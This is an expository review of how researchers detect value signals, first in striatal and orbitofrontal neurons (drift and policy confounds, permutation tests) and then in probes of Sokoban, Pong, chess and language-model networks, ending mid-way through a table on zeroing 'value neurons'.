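Neuroscientists have looked for value in the brain by recording neurons in animals that were learning which of two actions gave more reward, then searching for neurons whose activity correlated with the value of one action. For years, they did this without closely examining what else could produce such correlations. Several groups reported these neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. They classified between 12% and 40% of the neurons this way, depending on the statistical threshold, and the finding became widely accepted. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, then argued that every study they could find was open to at least one of two errors. Both errors can also affect probes of artificial networks.

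### How the standard analysis works

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions and receives a reward or nothing. This is a bandit problem, so an action's value is its expected reward. The reward probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change.

Researchers can't observe the animal's estimates, so they infer them from its choices. The usual model is a simple form of Q-learning. After a reward R, it updates the value of the chosen action i and leaves the other value alone:

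new Q_i = Q_i + alpha (R - Q_i)

The larger the difference Q_1 - Q_2, the more probable action 1 becomes. Researchers find the learning rate alpha that best fits the animal's choices, compute Q_1 and Q_2 for every trial, and fit the number of spikes (electrical pulses) that a neuron fires:

spikes = b_0 + b_1 Q_1 + b_2 Q_2 + error

This works like a probe in reverse, predicting one neuron's activity from the values. If exactly one of b_1 and b_2 is statistically significant, the neuron counts as an action-value neuron. If both are significant, it counts as a state-value neuron when they have the same sign and as a policy neuron when they have opposite signs.

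### Drift that looks like value

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount after every trial. They paired these neurons with action values from simulated learning sessions and ran the standard analysis, which classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same share it detected among neurons built to represent action values. They then ran the analysis on real recordings from unrelated experiments, including one in which anaesthetised rats heard tones.

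| Neurons paired with simulated action values | Share classed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, representing an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, random walk | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex, unrelated task | 36% |
| Rat auditory cortex, under anaesthesia | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, values from unrelated simulations | 43% |
| Expected by chance | 9.5% |

The significance threshold assumes every trial is an independent observation. But a drifting neuron fires at nearly the same rate on neighbouring trials, and a learned value also changes slowly. The simulated sessions had about 174 trials but only four blocks. If neither the rate nor the value changed within a block, a session would contain only four independent observations, and two unrelated series of four numbers are often strongly correlated by chance. The analysis computes its margin of error as if there were 174 independent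 observations, so a chance correlation looks significant.

Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*. Suppose an electrode shifts during a session, so that a neuron seems to fire more at the start. If the session happened to begin with a block in which the left side gave more reward, the neuron will seem to fire more for the left side.

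Longer sessions do not solve the problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false detections did not fall. For random-walk neurons, this share should in theory rise with the number of trials, because the threshold becomes easier to pass.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's remedy was a session permutation test, which counts a neuron as an action-value neuron only if its activity fits the values from its own session better than the values from nearly all of the many other sessions used for comparison. In simulations, the test classed about 10% of the random-walk neurons as action-value neurons, which is close to chance, and still detected 29% of the true ones. They then applied it to recordings of 214 neurons in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, from rats that had been learning a choice task. The share classed as action-value neurons fell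 from 32% to 3.6%, at a threshold where chance would give about 2%.

### Policy that looks like action value

The other error would remain even if neurons never drifted. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned with REINFORCE, which stores no action values. They gave it policy neurons, whose firing rates followed its probability of choosing action 1. One can still fit the Q-learning model to the animal's choices and extract "action values" from the fit. The standard analysis classed 38% of the policy neurons as action-value neurons and only 14% as policy neurons.

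The probability of choosing action 1 rises with Q_1 and falls with Q_2, so a policy neuron's activity correlates with both. But spike counts are noisy, and either correlation may fail to reach significance. If each has a 50% chance of reaching it, independently of the other, then 25% of policy neurons correlate significantly with both values, 25% with neither, and 50% with exactly one. Those in the last group are mistaken for action-value neurons when a correlation that isn't significant is treated as zero.

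Many studies had tried to prevent this by adding the animal's actual choice to the regression. That reduced the error only from 38% to 36%. A single choice is a noisy sample of the choice probability, so accounting for the choice leaves much of the policy signal in place.

A better approach uses the sum and the difference of the two action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein set the reward probabilities for the two actions to 0.1 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.5 and 0.1. The sums are 0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.6, and the differences are -0.4, 0.4, -0.4 and 0.4, so the two are uncorrelated, as they are whenever both action values have the same variance. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, a state-value neuron only the sum, and a neuron for one action's value both. To rule out drift as well, they mixed the four kinds of trial at random, marked each kind with its own cue,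 and used the true reward probabilities in the regression. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, against 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

We can infer only the difference between action values from choices, so to show that a neuron represents value and not just policy, we need evidence that its activity tracks the sum of the action values.

A neuron can pass both tests without being a pure action-value neuron. For example, a neuron that follows 3Q_1 - Q_2 would pass, because that equals the sum of Q_1 and Q_2 plus twice their difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that researchers must first decide which combinations count as an action value. They claim only that the existing evidence had not established action values in the striatum, not that the striatum lacks them.

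### The reply and later recordings

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from their own earlier experiments. These covered eight brain areas in 27 rats and three areas in three monkeys. For the rats, whose reward probabilities changed in blocks, they used four tests that allow for drift:

- Session permutation, as above.
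- Pseudosessions, which replace the other sessions with simulated ones from a learning model fitted to the same animal.
- Two methods that split a neuron's activity over the session into waves of different frequencies, keep the size of each wave and randomise its timing. The artificial neuron then fluctuates as slowly as the real one, but at unrelated moments.

In simulated neurons with no value signal, ordinary regression falsely detected one more than 10% of the time, instead of the expected 5%, while all four tests had false detection rates of about 5%. In the real recordings, pseudosessions and both wave methods found significant action-value signals in every rat brain area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

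Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation can be too strict. In their experiments, the better side switched at every new block, and blocks always lasted about 40 trials, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A true value neuron would therefore correlate with the values from other sessions too, making its correlation with the values from its own session stand out less. Pseudosessions have the same weakness because they copy the block structure. Yet session permutation found fewer value neurons than pseudosessions did in most areas. Shin and colleagues suggest that real sessions may share slow changes, such as declining motivation, that the learning model leaves out, which would count in favour of session permutation.

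The reply makes it unlikely that drift explains all the reported signals, although some doubt remains about the counts. Shin and colleagues tested each area as if its neurons were independent. Lebedeva and colleagues point out that neurons recorded together are correlated, which can also produce false positives, so they treat each session as one observation.

The reply gives less support to the idea that separate neurons encode each action's value. Depending on the area, 26% to 63% of action-value neurons also tracked the sum of the two values, and 13% to 43% also tracked the difference. At most 23% tracked an action value alone. Five of the eight rat areas represented the sum and difference more strongly than the individual action values. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas contain mixtures of these signals, in proportions that vary from neuron to neuron.

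More recent work routinely controls for drift. For example, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses pseudosessions for some of its variables. Separating policy from value remains harder. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues trained mice to work for stimulation of their dopamine neurons. They found that 20.2% of 5,109 striatal neurons followed action values, using a comparison that preserved slow fluctuations. But REINFORCE and other policy-based models fitted the mice's choices about as well as Q-learning did, and the experiment could not distinguish between them. The team used Q-learning values for convenience.

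Lebedeva and colleagues found another correlate in mice that often repeated an action whether or not it had been rewarded. They modelled each choice with two quantities, one that tracked past choices and one that tracked which choices had been rewarded. Before the mouse moved, activity in the front part of the secondary motor cortex correlated with the past-choice quantity but not significantly with the reward quantity. Silencing this area made the mice repeat their choices less. Neural activity can therefore predict and influence the next choice without representing how much reward the animal expects.

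### Stimulating and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Researchers have also tested value signals by intervention, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes where the firing of many neurons varies with the value of offered goods. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) showed monkeys two offers of juice, one after the other. A weak current applied to this region during the second offer made choices more variable but did not change how much of one juice the monkeys would trade for the other. The same current during the first offer did not make choices more variable. Because the monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing both, the team concludes that the region contributes to the comparison. In the team's earlier experiments, stronger currents had biased the choices,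 as if they had changed the value of the offers.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the middle part of the region while rats chose between flavoured pellets. The rats' average exchange rate between flavours stayed at about 1.65 to 1, and their choices became no more variable. The silencing had worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on the region. The group had earlier silenced the outer part, also without affecting choice.

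Both results can be right. Stimulating a region shows that its activity can affect choice, while silencing it shows whether the animal can choose without it. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits support such choices in parallel. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) likewise lists three other brain regions that have value signals and where interventions affect decisions. The studies also differ in species and task. In mice, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did make choices more variable.

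Researchers also disagree about whether the region represents value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews a rival theory from the early 2010s, which holds that the region represents the state of the task, such as which rule currently applies. This helps explain why animals with damage there can still learn which objects bring reward, a finding that is hard to explain if the region represents value. But monkeys with extensive damage could also still follow an unsignalled change of strategy, which counts against the rival theory. Some researchers now combine the two theories and propose that the region updates the values attached to task states. Recordings alone may not distinguish the theories, because if only one of two options is rewarded at a time, a neuron that signals the current state also correlates perfectly with the values of both options.

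### What carries over to artificial networks

Activations in a recurrent network can also drift over an episode, so ten episodes of 100 steps each may provide closer to ten independent observations than a thousand. Testing a probe on new episodes would expose an accidental match like the one from electrode drift, which differs between sessions, but it would not expose a probe that only tracks the step count, which rises in every episode. Swapping whole label sequences between episodes tests for that, but Shin and colleagues' objection then applies. If value rises in much the same way in every solved Sokoban level, the swapped labels resemble the real ones, and even a true value signal will barely stand out. The sample should therefore include episodes in which value follows a different pattern.

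Researchers can also mistake policy for value when they interpret a probe. In the corridor, the optimal values of moving right are 8.1, 9 and 10, and those of moving left are 7.29, 7.29 and 8.1. The sum of the two action values has a correlation of about 0.85 with their difference, which is the preference for moving right, so a probe that read only this preference would seem to read state value too. Choosing states across which the two action values have equal variance removes this correlation.

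The noise seen in single neurons is mostly absent in trained agents, because a network without random components produces the same activations whenever it receives the same inputs from the same starting state. Researchers can also record every unit in as many episodes as they like, whereas an electrode samples a few neurons for about one session. With millions of recorded steps, even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant, so the size of a probe's error matters more than whether it beats chance.

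The largest difference is that neuroscientists have to estimate an animal's values by fitting a model to its choices, whereas researchers who know a network's training reward can estimate its Q^pi without such a model. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' results show that models with and without action values can fit an animal's choices equally well.

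## What probes of game-playing networks have measured

Studies of networks that play Sokoban, Pong and chess have all reported finding something like value. But they used different labels, including a critic's output, a symmetry between two players, and the evaluation function of a different chess program, so their similar-sounding results support different claims.

### Sokoban: predicting the critic's output

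Taufeeque and colleagues fitted whole-board probes that predicted the critic's output from 64 numbers for each of the board's 100 squares. These probes had an R-squared of up to 99.7%. A smaller probe, which used the average of each of the 64 numbers over the board, still had an R-squared of 95.2% to 99.5%, depending on the layer. Another, which used one square at a time, had an R-squared of 41.0% to 79.2%.

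Averaging over the board discards almost all information about position but keeps totals, such as the number of squares with a certain property. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board and averaged probes are probably indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on, which almost fully determines the value. Other probes in the study could predict the agent's path from the same activations, so the information needed for this count is available.

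Counting would work so well because of how the reward is defined. If the agent goes on to solve a level in n steps and has u boxes left to place, its undiscounted return is 10 + u - 0.1n. Some of the network's channels mark solved and unsolved targets, so averaging them over the board can also supply u. Discounting makes the relation between value and n only slightly nonlinear. If n is spread evenly from 1 to 50, a linear function of n accounts for about 96% of the variance in the discounted finishing bonus and step penalties.

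The number of squares the agent will step on cannot explain the probes' scores on levels it fails. Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent tends to walk in cycles until time runs out. It steps on few distinct squares but gets a poor return, so a probe that only counted squares would predict a high value. The probes were fitted on hard levels, where such boards are probably common, so a score near 99% suggests that they also use other information, perhaps unsolved targets that no planned push will fill. Comparing a probe's predictions for an unsolvable board and a nearly finished one, where the agent will step on equally many squares, would show how much the probe relies on the count.

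One square can carry information about all the others, because at every step the network pools its activations over the whole board and feeds the result back to every square. This makes the single-square probe's scores less surprising. Taufeeque and colleagues also checked by eye whether this probe gave the values of different plans, and found no sign that it did. Partly for this reason, they conclude with low confidence that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

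The study is therefore evidence that a linear function of the earlier layers' activations can reproduce the critic's value estimate for the agent's current position, but not that the network also estimates the value of positions the agent might reach.

### The shaping inside the Sokoban reward

The critic's estimate also includes the box rewards. The plain task is the game with only the step penalty and the finishing bonus. If there were no discounting and the agent solved every level, the box rewards would be exact potential-based shaping, and the critic's value would exceed the plain task's value by the number of unplaced boxes.

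With gamma at 0.97, each box reward counts for less the later the agent receives it. Suppose the agent solves a level in 30 steps, the median for the training levels, and places its boxes on steps 9, 16, 23 and 30.

| Moment in the level | Unplaced boxes | Value in the plain task | Value with box rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2.14 | 4.48 | 2.34 |
| After the first box | 3 | 3.86 | 5.91 | 2.05 |
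| After the second box | 2 | 5.57 | 7.08 | 1.51 |
| After the third box | 1 | 7.69 | 8.52 | 0.83 |

At the start, more than half of the value the critic has to predict comes from the box rewards. Exact shaping would have added 4 at that point instead of 2.34.

The shortfall can change which solution is best. Suppose one solution takes 30 steps and places the boxes at steps 24, 26, 28 and 30, while another takes 32 steps and places them at steps 5, 10, 15 and 32. In the plain task, the shorter solution is worth 2.14 and the longer one 1.81. With the box rewards, the shorter one is worth 3.95 and the longer one 4.50, because three of the longer one's box rewards come much earlier. V* under the training reward is therefore sometimes the value of a longer solution, and a label computed from the shortest solutions would only approximate it.

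This incentive to place boxes early may have affected the network's play. The network solves some levels only when it gets six extra steps to compute before its first move. Without those steps, it places the first box on these levels about four steps too early. Retraining the network without the box rewards would show whether they contribute to the early placement.

Even without discounting, the box rewards can change which policy is better when episodes have a time limit. An episode's box rewards add up to the number of unplaced boxes at the start minus the number left at the end. This total is the same for every policy that solves the level, but it can differ between policies that fail. Suppose an agent can either place three boxes in a way that traps the fourth, or try a slower approach that has a 10% chance of solving the level in 30 steps and otherwise places no boxes. An unsolved level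 lasts 120 steps. Without the box rewards, the first option returns -12 and the second averages -10.1, so the second is better. With them, the first returns -9 and the second averages -9.7, so the first is better. A perfect player would never face this choice on a solvable level, but the trained network fails nearly a quarter of the medium-difficulty levels.

Time limits can also give one board several values. During training, each episode had a limit drawn at random from 91 to 120 steps. If the training code treated this limit as the true end of the episode, an unsolvable board where no more boxes could be placed was worth about -3.2 at the start and about -1.2 after 90 steps. The board image doesn't show the time, but the network has a memory and could keep track of it. Doing so would help a critic trained this way predict value, so a value probe might partly measure time on unsolvable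 boards.

### Probes for plans

Taufeeque and colleagues had more success with probes for future moves. For every square, their box-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box from there. This label comes from the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how anyone scales or shapes the reward.

They tested these probes by editing the activations h along each probe's weight vector p. The edit raises the probe's output to a chosen level alpha with the smallest possible change to the activations:

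h' = h + p (alpha - p . h) / (p . p)

If the output is already above alpha, the activations stay as they are. The table gives each probe's F1 score and how often the edit changed the behaviour as intended. The F1 score combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% |
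| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

Edits to the box direction often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. They succeeded 82.5% of the time if success only required producing one of the three other directions without obviously trapping the box. The probe for the next box scored slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but had less effect on behaviour.

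In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) fitted similar probes to an agent with the same design. They also fitted probes to the raw board, and these predicted the same labels much less accurately. The agent's layers therefore contain information about its future moves that a small linear probe cannot extract from the board alone.

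Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the unedited agent takes the short route. They edited the activations to remove the short route's squares from the agent's apparent plan and add the long route's first square. With edits to the last recurrent layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the routes were for the agent and 80.6% when they were for a box. Edits of similar size in random directions worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% figure had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across random probes, so random edits alone can sometimes turn the agent away from the short route.

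Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence for evaluation is qualitative. In several examples, the decoded plan first sends a box along an appealing route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one that works. The network could revise its plan by detecting that the first route is blocked, without estimating a return for either route. Bush and colleagues fitted no probe for value, so their results are consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues not finding the values of competing plans, but don't explain why.

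### Pong: finding value by symmetry

In a project update on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues describe trying to find value without labels. They trained agents with PPO to play two-player Pong and mainly studied one whose actor and critic have separate networks. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(s) is the value of situation s to one player and s' is the same situation from the other player's point of view, then f(s') should equal -f(s).

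They turned this rule into a loss by adapting Contrast Consistent Search, a method that fits a probe to pairs of related inputs. The first part of the loss penalises violations of the rule:

L_consistency = (f(s) + f(s'))^2

A probe that always outputs zero would satisfy this perfectly, so a second part pushes the outputs towards 1 and -1:

L_informative = (1 - |f(s)|)^2 + (1 - |f(s')|)^2

The total is L_consistency + alpha x L_informative, where alpha sets the weight of the second part.

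The method had some success in the late layers of the critic with some versions of the second part. In early layers and in the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Changing alpha didn't help much.

The loss explains this failure. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and -1 when it is on the other side is antisymmetric, meaning its output changes sign when the players swap places. In every pair, one output is 1 and the other is -1, so both parts of the loss are zero for any alpha, which is the lowest loss a probe can reach. A correct value does worse because most moments in a rally are not decisive. If both players have an even chance of winning the point, the correct values are 0 and 0, and the second part of the loss is 2. If the correct values are 0.6 and -0.6, it is 0.32. The method therefore favors the ball's side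 over the value even when the activations contain both exactly.

Antisymmetric features are easy to construct, because for any function g of the situation, g(s) - g(s') changes sign when the players swap places. In chess, the difference in material would pass the test. The loss is also the same for f and -f, so the sign of f does not indicate which player is winning.

Reward shaping leaves the same ambiguity. If the potential is antisymmetric, the two players' shaped rewards still add up to zero, and the shaped values still satisfy the rule. Against a fixed opponent, each player is in a single-player environment, so the shaping theorem applies to both. If we set the ball-side feature to zero at the end of each point, the feature is the value function of a reward that leaves each player's best responses unchanged.

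The rule may not hold exactly for the critic. This agent trained first against itself, then against a mixture of its current and earlier versions. If it wins 60% of evenly balanced points against that mixture, and a point is worth 1 to the winner and -1 to the loser, a correct critic would predict 0.2 from either side of the table, so the two values would add up to 0.4 instead of 0. The rule holds for perfect play and for an agent that only plays an identical copy of itself.

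Dumas and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned superficial features of the game instead of a true value function, but this does not follow from the unsupervised result, since the loss favours the ball's side whether or not the network has learned value. They also fitted supervised probes with the critic's output as the label, and these found value in the actor. This would be the more interesting result, because an actor with its own network has no value target, but the group computed no quantitative score for any of the probes. The critic's estimates were also mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could have reproduced much of the label by detecting a missed ball, which is visible on the screen.

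A commenter proposed moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the readout behaves like expected reward. Another check would compare the readout across consecutive frames. Between points there is no reward, so by the Bellman equation the value should stay nearly constant on average. The ball-side feature fails this check because it jumps between 1 and -1 whenever the ball crosses the middle, and the crossing is usually predictable. One could add the check to the loss, although the same commenter felt that a loss term based on the true reward would be "cheating".

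### AlphaZero and another program's evaluation

Chess has a simpler reward than Sokoban. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, with no step penalties or rewards for progress. Without discounting, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If a network was trained on this reward, we know the reward's scale and shaping, but the value of a position still depends on who is playing.

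| Label | Whose prospects it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| V* | Two perfect players | -1, 0 or 1 |
| AlphaZero's value output | AlphaZero playing itself with search | Between -1 and 1 |
| Return of the policy alone | The network choosing moves without search | Between -1 and 1 |
| Results of recorded human games | The people who played them | -1, 0 or 1 per game |
| Stockfish 8's evaluation | No particular player | Hundredths of a pawn |

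If perfect play from a position leads to a draw but Black has to find several difficult moves, V* is 0, yet White may win most games between people and a few of AlphaZero's games against itself. V*, human results and self-play results are therefore different labels, and a probe could fit one well and another badly.

The earliest of the chess studies used the last label in the table. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes for a wide range of human chess concepts at every layer and at many stages of training. The concept closest to value was the total score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions by combining hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. From 64,000 training steps on, the probe for this score had an R-squared above 0.75 after ten layers.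 The positions came from recorded games between people.

The controls were probes trained on the network's input and probes trained to predict random targets. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from its input. This supports the claim that AlphaZero computes much of what goes into Stockfish's score. It is weaker evidence about AlphaZero's own expected result, because the probes were not trained to predict it.

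McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's most extreme errors and found 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to detect this, because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges and corrects the score. Detecting it is more useful for AlphaZero's network, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. The probe's predictions for these positions may have been closer to White's real prospects than the Stockfish labels were, but R-squared counts the difference as error.

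McGrath and colleagues also did the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the players' counts of each piece type, the fitted weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material began to predict the output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful predictors from about 32,000. A probe for AlphaZero's value would therefore be hard to distinguish from a probe for material early in training, and easier to distinguish in later networks.

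They acknowledge that their probes might detect a quantity that only correlates with a concept, and explain why this is hard to rule out by changing the board. For example, if a queen is pinned because moving it would expose its king to check, changing the board so that the queen can't be captured also changes other facts about the position.

Using the value output as a label also has complications. It was trained to predict the results of games that AlphaZero played against itself with 800 search simulations per move, some random moves early on and noise in the search. These results therefore reflect stronger play than the network's alone, but not perfect play. In 80% of the games, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated score fell to 5% or less, and the game counted as a loss, so its estimates helped determine their own training targets. The other 20% continued to the end, so training could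 still correct the estimates for positions that AlphaZero would have wrongly resigned.

The simple reward also makes it harder to tell whether a probe has found value or confidence in winning. Every win earns the same reward, so the two differ only because of draws. Value is 0 both for a certain draw and for an even chance of winning or losing, but the chance of winning is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second. Researchers could separate the two by probing such positions or by retraining the network with a different reward for draws.

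### Leela: value and move choice in one network

Leela Chess Zero is an open chess program trained the same way as AlphaZero. Its value output is trained to predict the final result of each game, while its policy output is trained to match how often the search explored each move. The two outputs share their earlier layers but have different targets, so they can disagree.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many chess positions where a network's final move disagrees with its own value estimates. They passed the activations of intermediate layers through the policy output to see which move it would produce at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, the top move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong at the final layer. In 97.0% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the network estimated a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after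 the final one.

This measures something close to an advantage. A chess move leads to a single position and, unless it ends the game, earns no immediate reward, so its action value is the value of that position. The difference between two moves' action values equals the difference between their advantages. V* would be less informative here because the other moves in these puzzles are clearly inferior but do not always lose. If both moves win against perfect defence, their optimal advantages are both zero.

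The network's policy therefore does not always choose the move that leads to the position with the better estimate. Finding value in the shared layers would not show that the policy uses it to choose moves. But Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because the policy gets them wrong, so the 97.0% doesn't measure which output would choose better moves in general. They also got the two values by running the network on each resulting position, which the network doesn't do when it chooses a move from the original one.

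They attribute the wrong choices to a learned preference for safe play. They measured this preference by computing how much each layer's preferred moves would change, on average, features from Stockfish 8's evaluation such as king safety. They then edited the activations to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Edits in random directions did much less in their tests on general puzzles. They found the edit's direction by calculating how the activations affect the policy's preference for certain moves, so it was built to change move choice. The result supports their explanation of the policy's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the edited direction represents expected return.

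Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyzed a Leela network without choosing a label in advance. They trained an additional model to break each layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and worked out what some of them respond to. In layer 14, the deepest in their table, they identified one feature for high value and one for low value, and checked both against the network's own value output.

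The high-value feature should be active when the predicted value is above 0.8, an expected score of 90% if a draw counts as half a win. The predicted value was above 0.8 in 89.9% of the positions where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the positions above that threshold. For the low-value feature, which should be active below -0.8, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%. The first figure in each pair depends on how common positions beyond the threshold are in the data. If a fifth of positions were beyond it, a feature active at random would be right 20% of the time.

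These features mark positions that the network rates as nearly won or nearly lost. They aren't a graded estimate, since the test cannot distinguish a value of 0.1 from one of 0.7. They may also respond to a correlate of value, such as a large material lead.

Other work on Leela studies the moves the network considers. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained probes to predict the squares of future moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, but even for the seventh move they were more accurate than probes on a network with random weights. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. When he disrupted the activations at squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other.

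As in Sokoban, the network appears to represent possible future moves, and edits to these representations change what it plays. Nobody in these studies has shown that it assigns a value to each line, but researchers could test this with Cruz's puzzles. They could play out both lines, record the network's value output at the end of each, and fit a probe to predict the two values from the activations at the starting position. It would be evidence that the network compares the lines by value if lowering one predicted value made it switch lines, while lowering both equally did not.

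## What "value neurons" in language models show

When a language model solves a maths problem, the state is the text so far and each action is the next token (a word or part of one). With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no discounting, V^pi is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics in this setting. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the value before the first token is 0.6. A good first step may raise this to 0.8, and an algebra mistake may lower it to 0.1.

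Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report a small set of "value neurons" that encode this quantity and "dopamine neurons" that respond when it changes. These neurons are coordinates of the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They say the names describe a computational analogy and do not establish a biological correspondence.

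### Finding the coordinates

The value probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units. It takes the hidden state at one layer as input and outputs a single number, V. Xu and colleagues trained it by temporal differences, which means comparing each prediction with the next one instead of with the final reward:

delta_t = gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) before the end of the answer

delta_T = r - V(s_T) at the end

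Training reduces the squares of these errors. The reward first corrects the prediction at the last token, and the correction then spreads back through the text. Gamma is 0.99999, so a correct answer 1,000 tokens away is still worth 0.99.

This procedure leads to V^pi only if each update treats the next prediction as a fixed target, as temporal-difference learning normally does. Suppose the next token determines the outcome, so that the value is 0.5 before it and either 1 or 0 after it. The true values give a total squared error of 0.25, but predicting 0.5 and then 0.75 or 0.25 gives only 0.125, so a probe that minimised the total without fixing the targets would understate the change in value.

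Xu and colleagues scored the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and left the rest of the probe unchanged. The AUC barely fell even when only 1% of the inputs remained (about 36 of 3,584 coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model). They found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and on science, coding and instruction-following tasks as well as maths.

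The AUCs were moderate, between 0.59 and 0.73 for four models on two benchmarks. A moderate AUC does not count against the probe, because even a perfect readout of the model's chances of success can have a low AUC at this point. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. A probe that read out these chances exactly would have an AUC of 0.70, because the model would fail some of the easier questions and succeed on many of the harder ones.

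When Xu and colleagues tested the probes at the last token of the finished answer instead, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. At that point the true value is already 1 or 0, so the probe only has to recognise a correct answer rather than predict one. It could do this partly by detecting answers that ramble or stop at the 16,000-token limit.

### Question difficulty

All attempts at a question start from the same hidden state, so a probe at the end of the question can succeed only by telling questions apart. V^pi at that point is how easy the question is for this model, which correlates with how hard it is for most people and most models. A network could represent the question's topic, length and number of steps required without estimating its own chance of success.

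Xu and colleagues compared their value neurons with several other predictors, including the length of the question. The table gives each predictor's AUC, averaged over the four models. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Predictor of success | MATH500 | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.66 | 0.54 |
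| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Length alone does almost as well as the value neurons on MATH500. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length does better on both benchmarks. The differences are also uncertain because a fifth of MATH500 is only 100 questions. If the model answers 75 of them correctly, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06. The value neurons' figures come from the best pruning ratio, which favours them if Xu and colleagues chose that ratio on the same questions.

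They could answer that the value neurons predict better on average, and that the probe transfers. A probe trained on MATH500 predicted Llama's success on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with an AUC of 0.692, against 0.661 for question length. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a better one, such as other models' success rate on the same questions, might close the gap.

A more direct test would use two models with different strengths. If the first model's hidden states represent its own chances of success, they should predict its results better than the second model's, particularly on questions that only one of them can solve. Alternatively, a researcher could train a model further on geometry alone and apply the old probe to the same geometry questions as before. The model's chance of solving them would have risen, so the probe's output should rise too if it tracks value.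 The further training must be light enough that the old probe still works, which the researcher could check on questions where the model's success rate has not changed.

Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant, but it requires hidden states from after the model has started writing. The within-question result in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* suggests that language models hold information about their chances of success beyond the question's difficulty, but a probe scored at the end of the question cannot show this.

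### Zeroing the coordinates

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its value neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on maths, they set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. The unedited model solved 75.2% of MATH500.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
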